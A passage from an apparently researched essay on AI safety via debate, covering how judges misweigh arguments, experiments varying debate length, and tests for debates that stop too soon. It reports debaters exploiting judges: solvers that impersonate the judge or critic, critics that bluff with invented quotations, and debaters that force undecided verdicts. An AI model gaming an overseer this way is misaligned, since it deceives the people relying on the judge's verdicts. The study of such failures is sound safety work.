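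As a remedy, Shao and colleagues told the judge to count each source once. This helped Haiku when the reports were copies. But Opus and GPT-6.1-sol followed the instruction even when the reports were independent, so they discarded good evidence, and their typical error rose from almost nothing to about 21 percentage points. A judge who follows this rule makes the same mistake as one who averages, which hurts whichever side has several independent findings from one laboratory.

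Length can also mislead a judge. Kenton and colleagues' judge favoured long critiques. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), models ranked short arguments more accurately than long ones, and the difference shrank when the prompt included examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

### Misjudging how strong an argument is

A judge can add up the evidence correctly and still misjudge how much each piece should count. Igoe and colleagues gave models up to 16 real experimental results about a biological hypothesis, such as whether a drug suppresses a certain gene, and asked for a probability after each result. They then compared the size of each update with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true.

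Every model overreacted. Qwen3, a small open-weight model, did worst when answering without reasoning, with updates about eight times too large. At that rate, it would treat an argument with a strength of 0.5 as if it had a strength of nearly 4, and go from even odds to 98 percent instead of 62. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 overreacted less. They could tell more likely hypotheses from less likely ones, but by the usual squared-error score their probabilities were no better than answering 50 percent every time.

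These models were fairly consistent in how they combined evidence. Igoe and colleagues showed them a result, a mirror-image result pointing the other way, and then both together. The effect of the pair differed from the sum of the separate effects by 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6-sol and 1.55 for Claude Opus 5, compared with 7.54 for Qwen3 without reasoning. At even odds, these are errors of about 1.5, 9 and 35 percentage points. (The test says little about averaging, since two equal and opposite arguments also average to zero.)

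If the judge exaggerates every argument by the same factor and starts from even odds, the same side wins and only the confidence is wrong. But judges exaggerate some kinds of evidence more than others. In the drug experiments, most of the models gave too much weight to genome-wide summaries, which were only indirectly relevant, and all of them gave too little to results from other drugs that work in the same way. A debater whose case rests on those summaries would have an unearned advantage with the models that overweight them.

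Suppose the real judge's final belief never differs from the ideal judge's by more than *δ*, whatever the debaters say. Such mistakes then add at most *δ* to every error bound in the earlier sections, because each of the two final beliefs moves by at most *δ*. On problems like those of Shao and colleagues, *δ* would be close to 0.001 for the best models.

But the condition has to hold for every possible debate, because debaters will look for the exceptions. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, training debaters without extra restrictions will by default produce debaters who exploit the judge. Removing the exact figures also makes *δ* larger. When Shao and colleagues replaced the dependence figures with a verbal description, Opus matched the exact answer in only 319 of 998 cases and GPT-6.1-sol in only 435, partly because they no longer had enough information to calculate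 it.

Small mistakes can also accumulate. Suppose a judge misjudges each argument by a barely noticeable half deciban, or 0.115 in log-odds, always in the same side's favour. After ten rounds of two arguments each, the errors total 20 × 0.115 = 2.3, enough to move a belief from 24 percent to 76 percent. More rounds leave less evidence unheard, but they also give the judge more arguments to misjudge. In a debate where the sides challenge each other's sub-claims, the judge decides only the last sub-claim, so these mistakes have less chance to build up.

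Feature debates assume that a judge who catches a lie will punish it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that models don't always act on their own checks. They asked models whether a proposed answer to a logic problem was valid, and separately had them solve the problem with that answer shown. Models that had correctly rejected an answer adopted it anyway 93 to 100 percent of the time. With a judge like this, a debater can benefit from a lie that the judge can detect, and bounds that assume honest arguments don't apply. A designer could require a separate check of each disputed claim and let the result decide the dispute.

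### A judge who starts out wrong

Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as one who has the wrong prior over possible worlds but otherwise updates correctly. If such a judge is wrong only about hidden facts, the bound for declining importance still holds, and the mistake disappears once one side has revealed everything relevant.

A judge's wrong initial opinion about a claim continues to affect the verdict. Suppose the evidence is independent and the judge should start at even odds but starts at log-odds of −2.0, or 12 percent. If all the arguments together add 3.0, the judge ends up at 73 percent instead of the correct 95. The log-odds stay 2.0 too low however long the debate lasts. This matters little if the evidence is overwhelming, since arguments that add 8.0 bring the judge above 99 percent from either starting point. In a close debate, the side the judge already favours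 can win with a weaker case.

Language models can also give their prior too little weight. Kawada and Kellis recorded how likely models were to give each answer to an arithmetic problem, then showed them an answer from a tool or a user. The models gave their original beliefs between 0.20 and 0.65 of the weight they should have. Suppose a judge with a weight of 0.4 starts at log-odds of +3.0 and hears arguments worth −2.0. It should end at +1.0, or 73 percent, but instead ends at 0.4 × 3.0 − 2.0 = −0.8, or 31 percent. Underweighting the prior helps if the original belief was wrong, but it also lets a debater talk the judge out of a correct belief with a few poor arguments.

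Carro and colleagues studied judges with right and wrong beliefs about unfamiliar topics, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. They recruited people so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Before the debate, 41.3 percent of the judges picked the correct statement, and afterwards 57.6 percent did. When a single adviser argued for one answer instead, accuracy didn't improve.

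In one experiment, AI judges received instructions that gave them true or false beliefs. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate raised the accuracy of judges with true beliefs from 91.4 to 93.4 percent, but lowered that of judges with false beliefs from 13.1 to 8.1 percent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate raised the accuracy of judges with false beliefs from 3.5 to 20.2 percent. Both models are more than a year old, and a model told to hold a belief may only be acting as if it holds it.

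The Claude result is hard to explain with a wrong prior alone. If two judges add up the same arguments, a debate should shift both by the same amount, so debates that help one should usually help the other. The judges with false beliefs seem to have interpreted the arguments to fit those beliefs. If so, how strongly each argument counts depends on the judge's prior, and extra rounds can move such a judge further from the truth even when the honest debater has the better arguments.

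## Experiments that vary the length of a debate

To measure how the number of turns affects a verdict, an experimenter would vary only that number and keep the debaters, the judge and the total word count the same. Most experiments instead add text with every turn, so a judge who does better after three rounds than after one may have benefited from the replies or just from seeing more material.

The results also depend on whether the judge lacks information, such as a story that only the debaters have read, or can see everything but lacks the skill to work out the answer.

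### Four pixels or six

In 2018, Irving and colleagues ran an experiment with handwritten digits that closely resembles a feature debate. The judge was a small neural network that never saw a whole picture. Two players saw the whole picture, and the honest player named the right digit while the liar named a wrong one. They then took turns revealing one pixel at a time, four or six in total. The judge scored how well these pixels fit each of the ten digits, and the player whose digit scored higher won.

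The players couldn't lie about a pixel, and they played close to optimally because a search program simulated 10,000 continuations before each move. Irving and colleagues had trained the judge on random pixels, so, like the judge in a feature debate, it treated the pixels as if nobody had selected them.

The judge recognised 48.2 percent of the digits from four randomly chosen pixels and 59.4 percent from six. When the players picked the pixels, the honest player won 85.2 percent of the time with four and 88.9 percent with six.

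| Pixels | Who moves first | Honest player wins if the liar names a digit in advance | Honest player wins if the liar doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 83.8% | 51.0% |
| 4 | Liar | 86.7% | 68.4% |
| 4 | Average | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | Honest player | 87.4% | 67.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 90.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 | Average | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Part of the improvement over random pixels comes from the judge only having to compare two digits in the debate, instead of picking one out of ten. But the honest player had to beat all nine possible lies, one at a time, for a picture to count as a win. The last column is a fairer comparison, because the judge again chooses among ten digits and the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit. The judge still does better than with random pixels, by 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six, even though a liar picked half the pixels.

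Naming a digit in advance puts the liar at such a disadvantage because the honest player then knows what to refute. Suppose the picture shows a 4. If the liar has said 9, the honest player can use every pixel to distinguish a 4 from a 9. If the liar hasn't committed, the same pixels also have to rule out 7, 1 and all the other digits, and the liar can wait to see which of these still looks plausible.

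Each player does better moving second. The judge looks only at the final set of pixels, so the second player can follow any winning plan the first player would have had, by choosing each pixel as if the opponent's latest one weren't there yet. With perfect play, the honest player therefore wins every picture moving second that it would win moving first. With four pixels and a committed liar, the honest player wins 83.8 percent of the pictures in either order and loses 13.3 percent in either order. The order decides only the remaining 2.9 percent, so most of the judge's errors occur regardless of who moves last. When the liar doesn't have to commit, the order decides 17.4 percent.

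Going from four pixels to six removed a quarter of the errors when the liar had to commit, and more than a third when the liar didn't. But Irving and colleagues trained a separate judge for each length, so each judge was tested on the same number of pixels it was trained on. A judge who expects six arguments and has to decide after four might do worse.

Some of the remaining errors come from the rules, which let the players reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, not the empty background. In most of the successful lies, the dishonest player claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, for example that a 5 was an 8. The honest player could have refuted this by revealing an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules didn't allow it.

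### Stories the judge hasn't read

The first experiments with written arguments, in 2022, found no benefit from debate. They used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hired writers argued for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters and picked one to three short excerpts from the story as evidence. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds per question to skim the story and choose between two answers. The workers did best when they saw the excerpts without the arguments, and worst when they had only the story.

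The writers had worked separately, so neither argument answered the other. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need more turns, and tried a second one in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). In the second turn, writers attacked each argument, again using excerpts. Sixteen judges answered after each turn, with up to five minutes for each decision. For comparison, they also answered questions after seeing the excerpts but not the arguments. Judges could abstain, and the payment rules encouraged them to do so when they were less than 60 percent sure, a threshold later raised to 75 percent.

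| What judges saw | Abstain below | Correct after one turn | Correct after two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts only | 60% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Excerpts and arguments | 60% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Excerpts only | 75% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Excerpts and arguments | 75% | 60.6% | 64.7% |

In the last row, the second turn seems to add about 4 points. But judges who saw only the extra excerpts gained almost as much, so the counter-arguments probably weren't the reason. Parrish and colleagues found no significant effect of either the arguments or the second turn on how often judges were right when they gave an answer. The second turn also came with more text and more time, so even a clear gain would have been hard to attribute to the replies.

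In both experiments, judges could look at the story, which left less for a debate to add. Even a single turn can help a judge who can't see the story. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes debates in which a version of Claude 2 wrote an opening argument for each answer, and a judge that hadn't seen the story picked between them. Earlier attempts with several rounds had failed because the models lost coherence and didn't engage with their opponents. The judge was right 73.1 percent of the time before training and 77.7 percent after training on questions with known answers. A judge that saw only the question was right about 67 percent of the time, with or without training.

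Michael and colleagues also hid the story from the judge in the short-story debates described earlier, but their debaters were people, many from a university debating team, and the judge could ask questions. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 percent after hearing a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for the sessions with an adviser, and revealed only 3.5 percent of the story.

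Michael and colleagues changed much more than the length of the debate, so we can't conclude that two turns are too few and three are enough. Their judges couldn't read the story, their debaters were more experienced, and the judge took part. The judges also chose the length, presumably continuing longer when a question was hard, so comparing their short debates with their long ones wouldn't show the effect of another round either.

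Some of the judges seem to have stopped too early. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts, the judge decided after one round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8 percent, the judge changed sides and ended the debate immediately. These figures cover only wrong verdicts, so they don't measure how often judges who stopped after one round were right.

Extra rounds helped the judge much less when the debaters were AI models. Human debates gave the judge an average of 0.09 bits of information per round, nearly twice the 0.05 that the scoring rule deducted for each extra round. Debates between two copies of GPT-4 ran for 3.8 rounds on average and gave about 0.00 bits per round. Judges still picked the right answer in 78 percent of them, but the rule penalized confident mistakes so heavily that they cancelled out the gains from correct answers. One reason is that GPT-4 repeated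 itself. In its debates, 35 percent of the quoted material had already appeared, compared with 3 percent in the human debates.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared debates with different numbers of rounds. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for opposite answers to 400 QuALITY questions for up to six rounds, and AI judges chose between the answers without seeing the story. The judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. With more rounds, GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became significantly less accurate, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate.

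With a single adviser, more rounds improved accuracy. The judge could question the adviser between rounds, and advisers defending a wrong answer became less convincing as the questions continued. Khan and colleagues suspect that in the debates, the debater with the wrong answer became more persuasive over time.

Another of their experiments may explain why. Software marked which quotes came from the story, and the judge did best when it saw only quotes, worse with quotes and arguments together, and worst with arguments alone. If debaters use their best quotes early, later rounds consist mostly of argument, which helps the side without good quotes. The usual limit was 150 words per argument, so a six-round debate probably had about twice as much text as a three-round one, and the judge may simply have struggled with the length.

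Khan and colleagues still used three rounds in their main experiments, so that debaters could criticise each other in the second and defend themselves in the third. With these debates, AI judges were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent without debate, and human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent. Asking GPT-4-Turbo for several verdicts on the same debate and taking the majority added another 4 points. Rounds beyond the second brought no such gain.

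### Problems the judge can see but can't solve

In mathematics and programming, the judge can usually see the whole problem and the proposed answer. Debaters have no hidden story to quote from, so they can help only by pointing to something the judge overlooked.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a weak judge needs more than one criticism. A strong model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic, another copy of the model, said whether it agreed and why. Usually, both sides could then reply. In a shorter version, the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement. The judge was always a weaker model than the debaters. On the logic puzzles, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 percent by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 percent.

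Elasky and colleagues scored the judges using macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. They compared full debates with sessions in which the first model defended its answer and nobody criticised it. They also reviewed a sample of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the answer for itself.

| Debaters and judge | Gain from debate | Judge checks, with no critic | Judge checks, with one criticism | Judge checks, with replies too |
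|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 25% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, although the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these pairings, the replies added nothing measurable, and judges gave the same verdict with and without them 94 to 99 percent of the time. After the opening criticism, the judge's score was already within 3 points of the critic's own, so further arguments from the same two models could add little.

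In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These judges tended to summarise what the critic said instead of checking it. The replies made them check more often but didn't improve their scores, so extra rounds don't help when the critic knows no more than the judge.

In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried a wider range of lengths on a different problem. They collected 11,100 responses that AI models had given to harmful requests, most of them disguised to get past the models' safeguards, and had people rate how unsafe each response was. One small model, Qwen3-14B, played a critic who looked for safety violations, a defender who disputed them, and the judge. They measured agreement with the human ratings on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

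| Maximum number of rounds | Agreement with people | Cost of 10,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | $1.24 |
| 1 | 0.696 | $2.87 |
| 2 | 0.714 | $3.60 |
| 3 | 0.733 | $4.13 |
| 4 | 0.726 | $4.36 |
| 5 | 0.722 | $4.66 |

The first round accounts for about three quarters of the improvement. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline after three rounds to noise and accumulated errors in longer debates. But the decline is only 0.011 and may be due to chance, which could move each figure by about 0.007 with this many responses.

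The numbers of rounds are also maximums, since a debate ended early if the critic and the defender agreed on the level of risk or began to repeat themselves. Raising the maximum from three rounds to five increased the cost by only 13 percent, which suggests that few debates went past three rounds. Those that did were probably the hardest cases, and the extra rounds could have done considerable harm in those cases while barely changing the overall figure.

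The judge in this study could see the request and the response, so it was limited by skill rather than information. Each round added text, and Lin and colleagues didn't compare three short rounds with one long round of the same total length. Using a better judge helped slightly more than adding the debate. GPT-4o reached 0.759 without a debate, at about twice the cost.

### When a rebuttal helps a weak judge

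A debate can also affect what the debaters learn. In the August 2026 mathematics experiments described earlier, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the solver whenever the weaker judge accepted its answer. They compared training in which the judge saw only the solution with training in which it also saw a critique, or a critique and a rebuttal.

Without a critique, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. By 60 percent of the way through training, nearly all its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. The judge accepted more answers, while fewer of them were right. With a critique, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6 percent without one. Training on the true answers instead of the judge's verdicts gave 77.3 percent.

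In early tests with this judge, the rebuttal made no difference. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge stayed accurate for longer with the critique than without it, and for longest with the rebuttal as well. With the weakened judge and the rebuttal, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had with the stronger judge and no rebuttal.

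This seems to contradict Elasky and colleagues, who found that replies added nothing, even for weak judges. But the critics in the two studies behaved very differently. Elasky and colleagues hadn't trained their critics to win, and the critics were free to agree with an answer. The critics' mistakes were mostly accepting bad answers, which further replies are unlikely to correct when both models agree. Kenton and colleagues rewarded their critic for every answer the judge rejected. When the judge was weakened, the critic learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the question. The solver could expose such a bluff only if it had another turn.

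A rebuttal may therefore matter most when the critic has learned to win by any means and the judge can't recognize a false accusation without help. Elasky and colleagues say their result applies only to judging answers and that replies might still be useful in training.

The rebuttal also gave the solver the last word, but this can't fully explain the improvement. Since most solutions were right, a judge who simply believed the last speaker would usually be right, but Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with a correlation that is zero for a judge who accepts everything. They also noticed that the weakened judge paid more attention to the mathematics when there was a rebuttal. The solver's rebuttals, however, relied increasingly on bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic.

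The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. The critique and the rebuttal each added as many as 150 words, and training a critic meant that only half of each training batch went towards improving solutions. Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by giving it no room to work through a problem by itself. It was still the same model, and it may have been able to follow a specific point once the solver spelled it out. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did worse after two rounds in Khan and colleagues' debates, was a less capable model overall, and both sides in those debates got the extra turns. A weak judge can therefore do better or worse after another turn, depending on why it is weak and who gets to speak.

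### People and models after three rounds

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues compared judges' answers before and after three rounds, so it can't show whether one round would have been enough. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no hidden text to quote from. The human judges weren't experts in the topics, and the AI judges were mostly older or smaller models than the debaters.

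Human judges improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, as described earlier, but AI judges with no beliefs assigned to them had mixed results:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

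Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma, a small open-weight model, answered many questions correctly before the debate but did no better than chance afterwards, so it would have been most accurate with no debate at all. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by a similar amount after advice from a single adviser, so its decline may have more to do with how easily it changes its answers than with debate.

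Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people more than it helps weaker AI models, but the two groups were not equally accurate before the debates. The human judges, about half of whom held a false belief about the topic, were at first wrong more often than right. Most of the AI judges already knew the answer, so a debate could correct few of them and mislead many. A fairer comparison would need to start with equally accurate people and models, and stop some of the debates after one or two rounds.

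### Discussions without a separate judge

Researchers also use "debate" for a method in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The final answer is often the one most of them give. No model has to defend a wrong answer, and there is no separate judge to persuade, so the best number of rounds for this method is weak evidence of how long a judge should listen to two opponents.

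Experiments differ on how many rounds improve accuracy. In *When Order Matters* (2026), three models discussed 50 difficult science questions, and most of the gain in accuracy came by the fourth round. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models exchanged feedback for one to five rounds, and their final answers were most accurate after one round, at 79.7 percent. In longer discussions, one of the models sometimes got stuck in a loop.

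Extra rounds of discussion tend to produce agreement without necessarily improving accuracy. Carro and colleagues found this when they let judges talk to each other after a debate. Accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent in groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus. When consensus wasn't required, judges in the minority changed their answer 25 percent of the time, and judges in the majority 8 percent. Minority judges who had started with a true belief about the topic gave up a right answer more often than the other minority judges gave up a wrong one. Human judges in small groups were right 63.0 percent of the time after the debate and 62.2 percent after discussing it for up to ten minutes.

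## How to tell that a debate has stopped too soon

Researchers who test debate can usually count the wrong verdicts because they know the right answers. Someone who uses debate on a question that nobody can answer has to look for warning signs in the debate itself. Each of the several proposed signs reveals some debates that ended too soon but misses others.

### Swapping the speaking order

Suppose the judge's final belief is 0.4 if the high side speaks first and 0.7 if the low side does. By Corollary 11 in Kovařík and Carey, if both answers lie between these two beliefs, the debater who speaks second receives a payoff equal to the distance between the answers. For example, suppose the answers are 0.45 and 0.65. If the high side speaks second, the final belief of 0.7 is 0.05 from its answer and 0.25 from the low side's, so the high side gains 0.2 and the low side loses 0.2. These payoffs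 are reversed if the low side speaks second.

As before, the error is at least half the distance between the two beliefs, or 0.15 here, because the truth can't be close to both. The error is exactly 0.15 only if the truth is the midpoint, 0.55. (The paper's formula for the midpoint has a minus sign where it needs a plus.) Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order as a simple test. If the payoffs change a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth.

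Payoffs don't always show the difference, though. If both debaters answer 0.55, both are playing optimally and receive zero in either order. A designer can avoid this problem by comparing the judge's beliefs instead, or by assigning the debaters the answers 0 and 1. The debater with the answer 1 then receives −0.2 in one order and 0.4 in the other, and the possible error is at least a quarter of the difference between those payoffs.

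Real debaters also vary from one run to the next, so the designer has to repeat some debates in the same order to see how often the verdict changes anyway. The designer should also compare the orders question by question, because if half the questions favour the first speaker and half favour the last, the overall win rates are equal even if the order decides every verdict.

Swapping the speaking order shows that the one-round debate about six switches that are rarely up stopped too soon, because the judge's probability ends at 0.06 or 0.95 depending on who speaks last. But getting the same result in both orders doesn't show that a debate ran long enough. After five rounds, the judge ends at 0.5 on the fair switches and at 0.001 on the correct fifteen-step proof, whoever speaks first. When the evidence is independent, the order never matters, so a swap can't reveal how much either side has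 left out.

A swap can miss most wrong verdicts. In the experiment with handwritten digits by Irving and colleagues, with four pixels and perfect play, about 90 percent of the wrong verdicts would stay the same after a swap if the liar names a digit in advance, and 78 percent if the liar doesn't.

A difference between the orders can also come from the judge rather than the time limit. The judge who discounted older arguments ended at 65 or 85 percent depending on the order, even after the debaters had said everything, so more rounds wouldn't have helped.

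Irving and colleagues list several ways to remove an order advantage. Both sides can speak at once, the judge can compare two debates with the order reversed, or the disadvantaged side can get a bonus, like the 6.5 points that the second player gets in Go. A bonus makes the game fairer, but it can also hide an order advantage that would have shown that the debate stopped too soon. In the one-round lamp debate, a handicap of 2.9 in log-odds for the last speaker would bring the judge to about 52 percent in either order, even though the lamp is off.

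### Asking the judge along the way

Irving and colleagues also suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements to see whether it is settling. If each new statement near the end still moves the judge to the other side, the debate isn't working.

Here is how both tests do on four debates from earlier sections, all with a large error:

| Debate | Final belief in the two orders | Change in the last round | True answer |
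|---|---|---|---|
| Six switches, rarely up but all up this time, one round | 0.06 or 0.95 | 0 or 0.89 | 0 |
| Six fair switches, five rounds | 0.5 in both | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Correct proof with fifteen steps, five rounds | 0.001 in both | 0.0005 | 1 |
| 24 independent arguments, three rounds | 0.91 in both | 0.05 | 0.001 |

In the first row, the judge's opinion changes sharply only if the high side speaks last. If the low side speaks last, neither debater wants to reveal a switch, and the judge's opinion stays at 0.06 throughout.

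The result in the last row gets worse if the arguments are weaker and more numerous. Suppose the "no" side has two hundred arguments with a strength of 0.05 instead of twenty with a strength of 0.5. Their total strength is the same, and the true answer is still 0.1 percent. After three rounds, the judge's belief in "yes" is at 96 percent. The "yes" side has no arguments left, and each further round lowers that belief, at first by only 0.2 percentage points. The verdict changes to "no" in round 68, and no round after the third moves the belief by more than 1.25 points. Each of these arguments is less than half as strong as the weakest evidence Turing thought human intuition could notice.

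An argument of strength *s* changes a probability by at most about *s*/4. A judge who stops when the belief moves by less than 5 percentage points can therefore miss any number of arguments weaker than 0.2. A judge who is nearly certain can miss even stronger arguments. For example, an argument of strength 0.5 against a claim lowers the belief from 98.9 to 98.2 percent.

Recording log-odds instead of probabilities helps with this. In the debate about the proof, the log-odds keep rising by about 0.69 every round while the probability barely moves. But the judge would have to distinguish a 0.05 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance, which few people can do reliably. The fair switches look settled on either scale.

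Because frequent questions can encourage recency, they may also cause some of the swings that the designer is trying to measure.

### Winning by admitting ignorance

The debaters usually know more than the judge about what remains unsaid. To use this knowledge, Irving and colleagues propose rewarding a debater who admits that the question is too hard for the debate and successfully defends that admission.

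Their example is a dispute about who wins a board game with perfect play, in a debate limited to 100 moves. Alice says the game will go on too long to decide. The two then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. Bob shows that the limit was long enough if he wins within 100 moves, and Alice shows that it was too short if the game is still going after 100 moves.

Alice has to show that Bob can't avoid long games without giving up his claim, not just that long games exist. Professional games of Go very rarely last more than 400 moves, even though mathematicians have constructed artificial ones with more than 10⁴⁷. Suppose Bob says that the value of a game is at most 4, and the debate allows two moves. If he can always steer the game to a 4 or a 2 within two moves, the longer games are irrelevant. But if the only way to keep the game short leads to a 10, Alice can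 prove that two moves aren't enough.

The same approach would help with the fifteen-step proof. In five rounds, nobody can show that all the steps are right, so an honest debater can answer "undecided" and challenge the opponent to produce a wrong step. If the proof is correct, the opponent can't produce one, and the judge no longer calls a correct proof false. If a step is wrong, the opponent shows it immediately, and the answer "undecided" fails.

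It is much harder to defend "I don't know" as an answer when the judge can't see what is missing. After three rounds about the 24 independent arguments, the "no" side could truthfully say that it has 18 more. But it has no time to present them, and a debater with none left could make the same claim. A judge can see that a board game isn't over, or that a sixth switch is still hidden, but can't see how many arguments a debater has left.

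Debaters may plead ignorance on every question, since a debater who is about to lose has little reason not to. Suppose a debate is too short to settle 20 percent of questions, and the losing side always pleads ignorance. If the judge accepts 90 percent of the justified pleas and 30 percent of the unjustified ones, 42 percent of debates end undecided. More than half of those debates could have settled the question.

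A debater can also make a question take longer to settle. The honest debater in the vaccine example ran out of turns only because the other side kept making accusations. "Undecided" is a better result than rejecting a good vaccine, but a debater who makes enough accusations could force an undecided result on any question.

Irving and colleagues call this a balance issue and think designers can only partly measure it. Designers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless. They might not notice when a debater answered confidently but should have admitted ignorance, if the opponent couldn't persuade the judge that the question was too hard.

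### Stopping when the verdicts settle

Several recent methods end discussions between language models automatically, mostly to save computation. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model judge the same questions, read each other's answers and revise their own for up to ten rounds. After each round, they counted how many of the seven were right on each question and fitted a distribution to these counts. They stopped once the largest gap between the cumulative distributions from consecutive rounds had been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

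The stopping rule ended the discussions after two to eight rounds and lowered accuracy by at most 1.03 percentage points compared with running all ten. Waiting for a second stable round was sensible, because with Gemini 2.0 Flash on one set of questions, the change fell below 0.05 by round 3, rose again, and stayed low only from round 6. Compared with a fixed three rounds, however, the rule saved no rounds with the same model, which needed four to eight and gained no more than about 0.6 points.

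This rule wouldn't work for a real debate, because it needs the right answers and stops a whole set of questions at once. The results also show that stable verdicts can be wrong. By round 2, the seven judges tended to be either all right or all wrong. With Llama-3.1-8B on one set of questions, accuracy settled at 73.7 percent after seven rounds of discussion, compared with 81.8 percent for a majority vote without any discussion.

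In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024) studied a setup closer to AI safety via debate. Two advocates argue for different answers for up to five rounds, and a judge scores both after each round. The debate ends when the gap between their scores stabilizes or the budget runs out, and a jury of models then reads the transcript and votes. Of 1,200 debates, 58 percent ended by round 2, and the method used 40 percent fewer tokens than five fixed rounds.

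When Harrasse and colleagues made debates continue past the stopping point, only 6 percent of the verdicts changed, mostly in cases that had been close to a tie. Continuing a debate gives more direct evidence than a stable score does, because it shows whether further argument would have changed the verdict. They report that stopping early kept accuracy at 92 percent, but their main results give 86.3 percent for the same method on one benchmark, and they don't explain the discrepancy. Their proof that longer debates become reliable assumes that the expected score difference approaches the true one, so it can't show that a stable difference is correct.

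*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) adapts Wald's test to decide when a debate should stop. Three models discuss a question, and after each round a judge model scores their agreement from 0 to 1. Morandi first used 40 questions with known answers to learn which scores are typical when the group ends up right and when it ends up wrong. Each new score then updates the log-odds that the group is right, and the discussion stops when they pass ±2.94 or after eight rounds.

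| Questions | Method | Correct | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Vote without discussion | 99.0% | 3 |
| School mathematics | Five rounds | 99.0% | 15 |
| School mathematics | Wald's test | 97.0% | 4.1 |
| Multiple choice | Vote without discussion | 94.4% | 3 |
| Multiple choice | Five rounds | 93.8% | 15 |
| Multiple choice | Wald's test | 94.2% | 32 |

The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. On the mathematics problems, agreement scores averaged 0.85 when the group was right and 0.38 when it was wrong, so agreement was a good sign of a correct answer. The test almost always stopped the debate after one round. On the multiple-choice questions, the averages were 0.93 and 0.95, so the models agreed just as strongly on wrong answers. The test let the debate run to the limit on 99.5 percent of these questions. A designer can therefore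 use the 40 practice questions to detect when agreement is uninformative, provided that those questions resemble the real ones.

Morandi also simulated a simpler rule that stops when the agreement score changes by 0.05 or less from one round to the next. It was right about whether the group had usefully converged 50.1 percent of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 98.3 percent for Wald's test. But the simulation drew each round's score independently, so two similar scores in a row occurred only by chance. A stable score might be more informative in a real discussion, where the models' answers depend on earlier rounds.

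In *Meta-Moderator* (2026), a trained model decides after each round whether to continue and also gives the final answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, letting this moderator choose the length instead of fixing it at three rounds raised accuracy on all five sets of questions, by between 2 points on school mathematics and 10 points on yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning. Choosing when to stop seems to have both improved the answers and reduced computation. But the moderator's training may have prepared it for discussions of the length it chooses, which would put it at a disadvantage when the length is fixed.

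### Debaters who want to stop early

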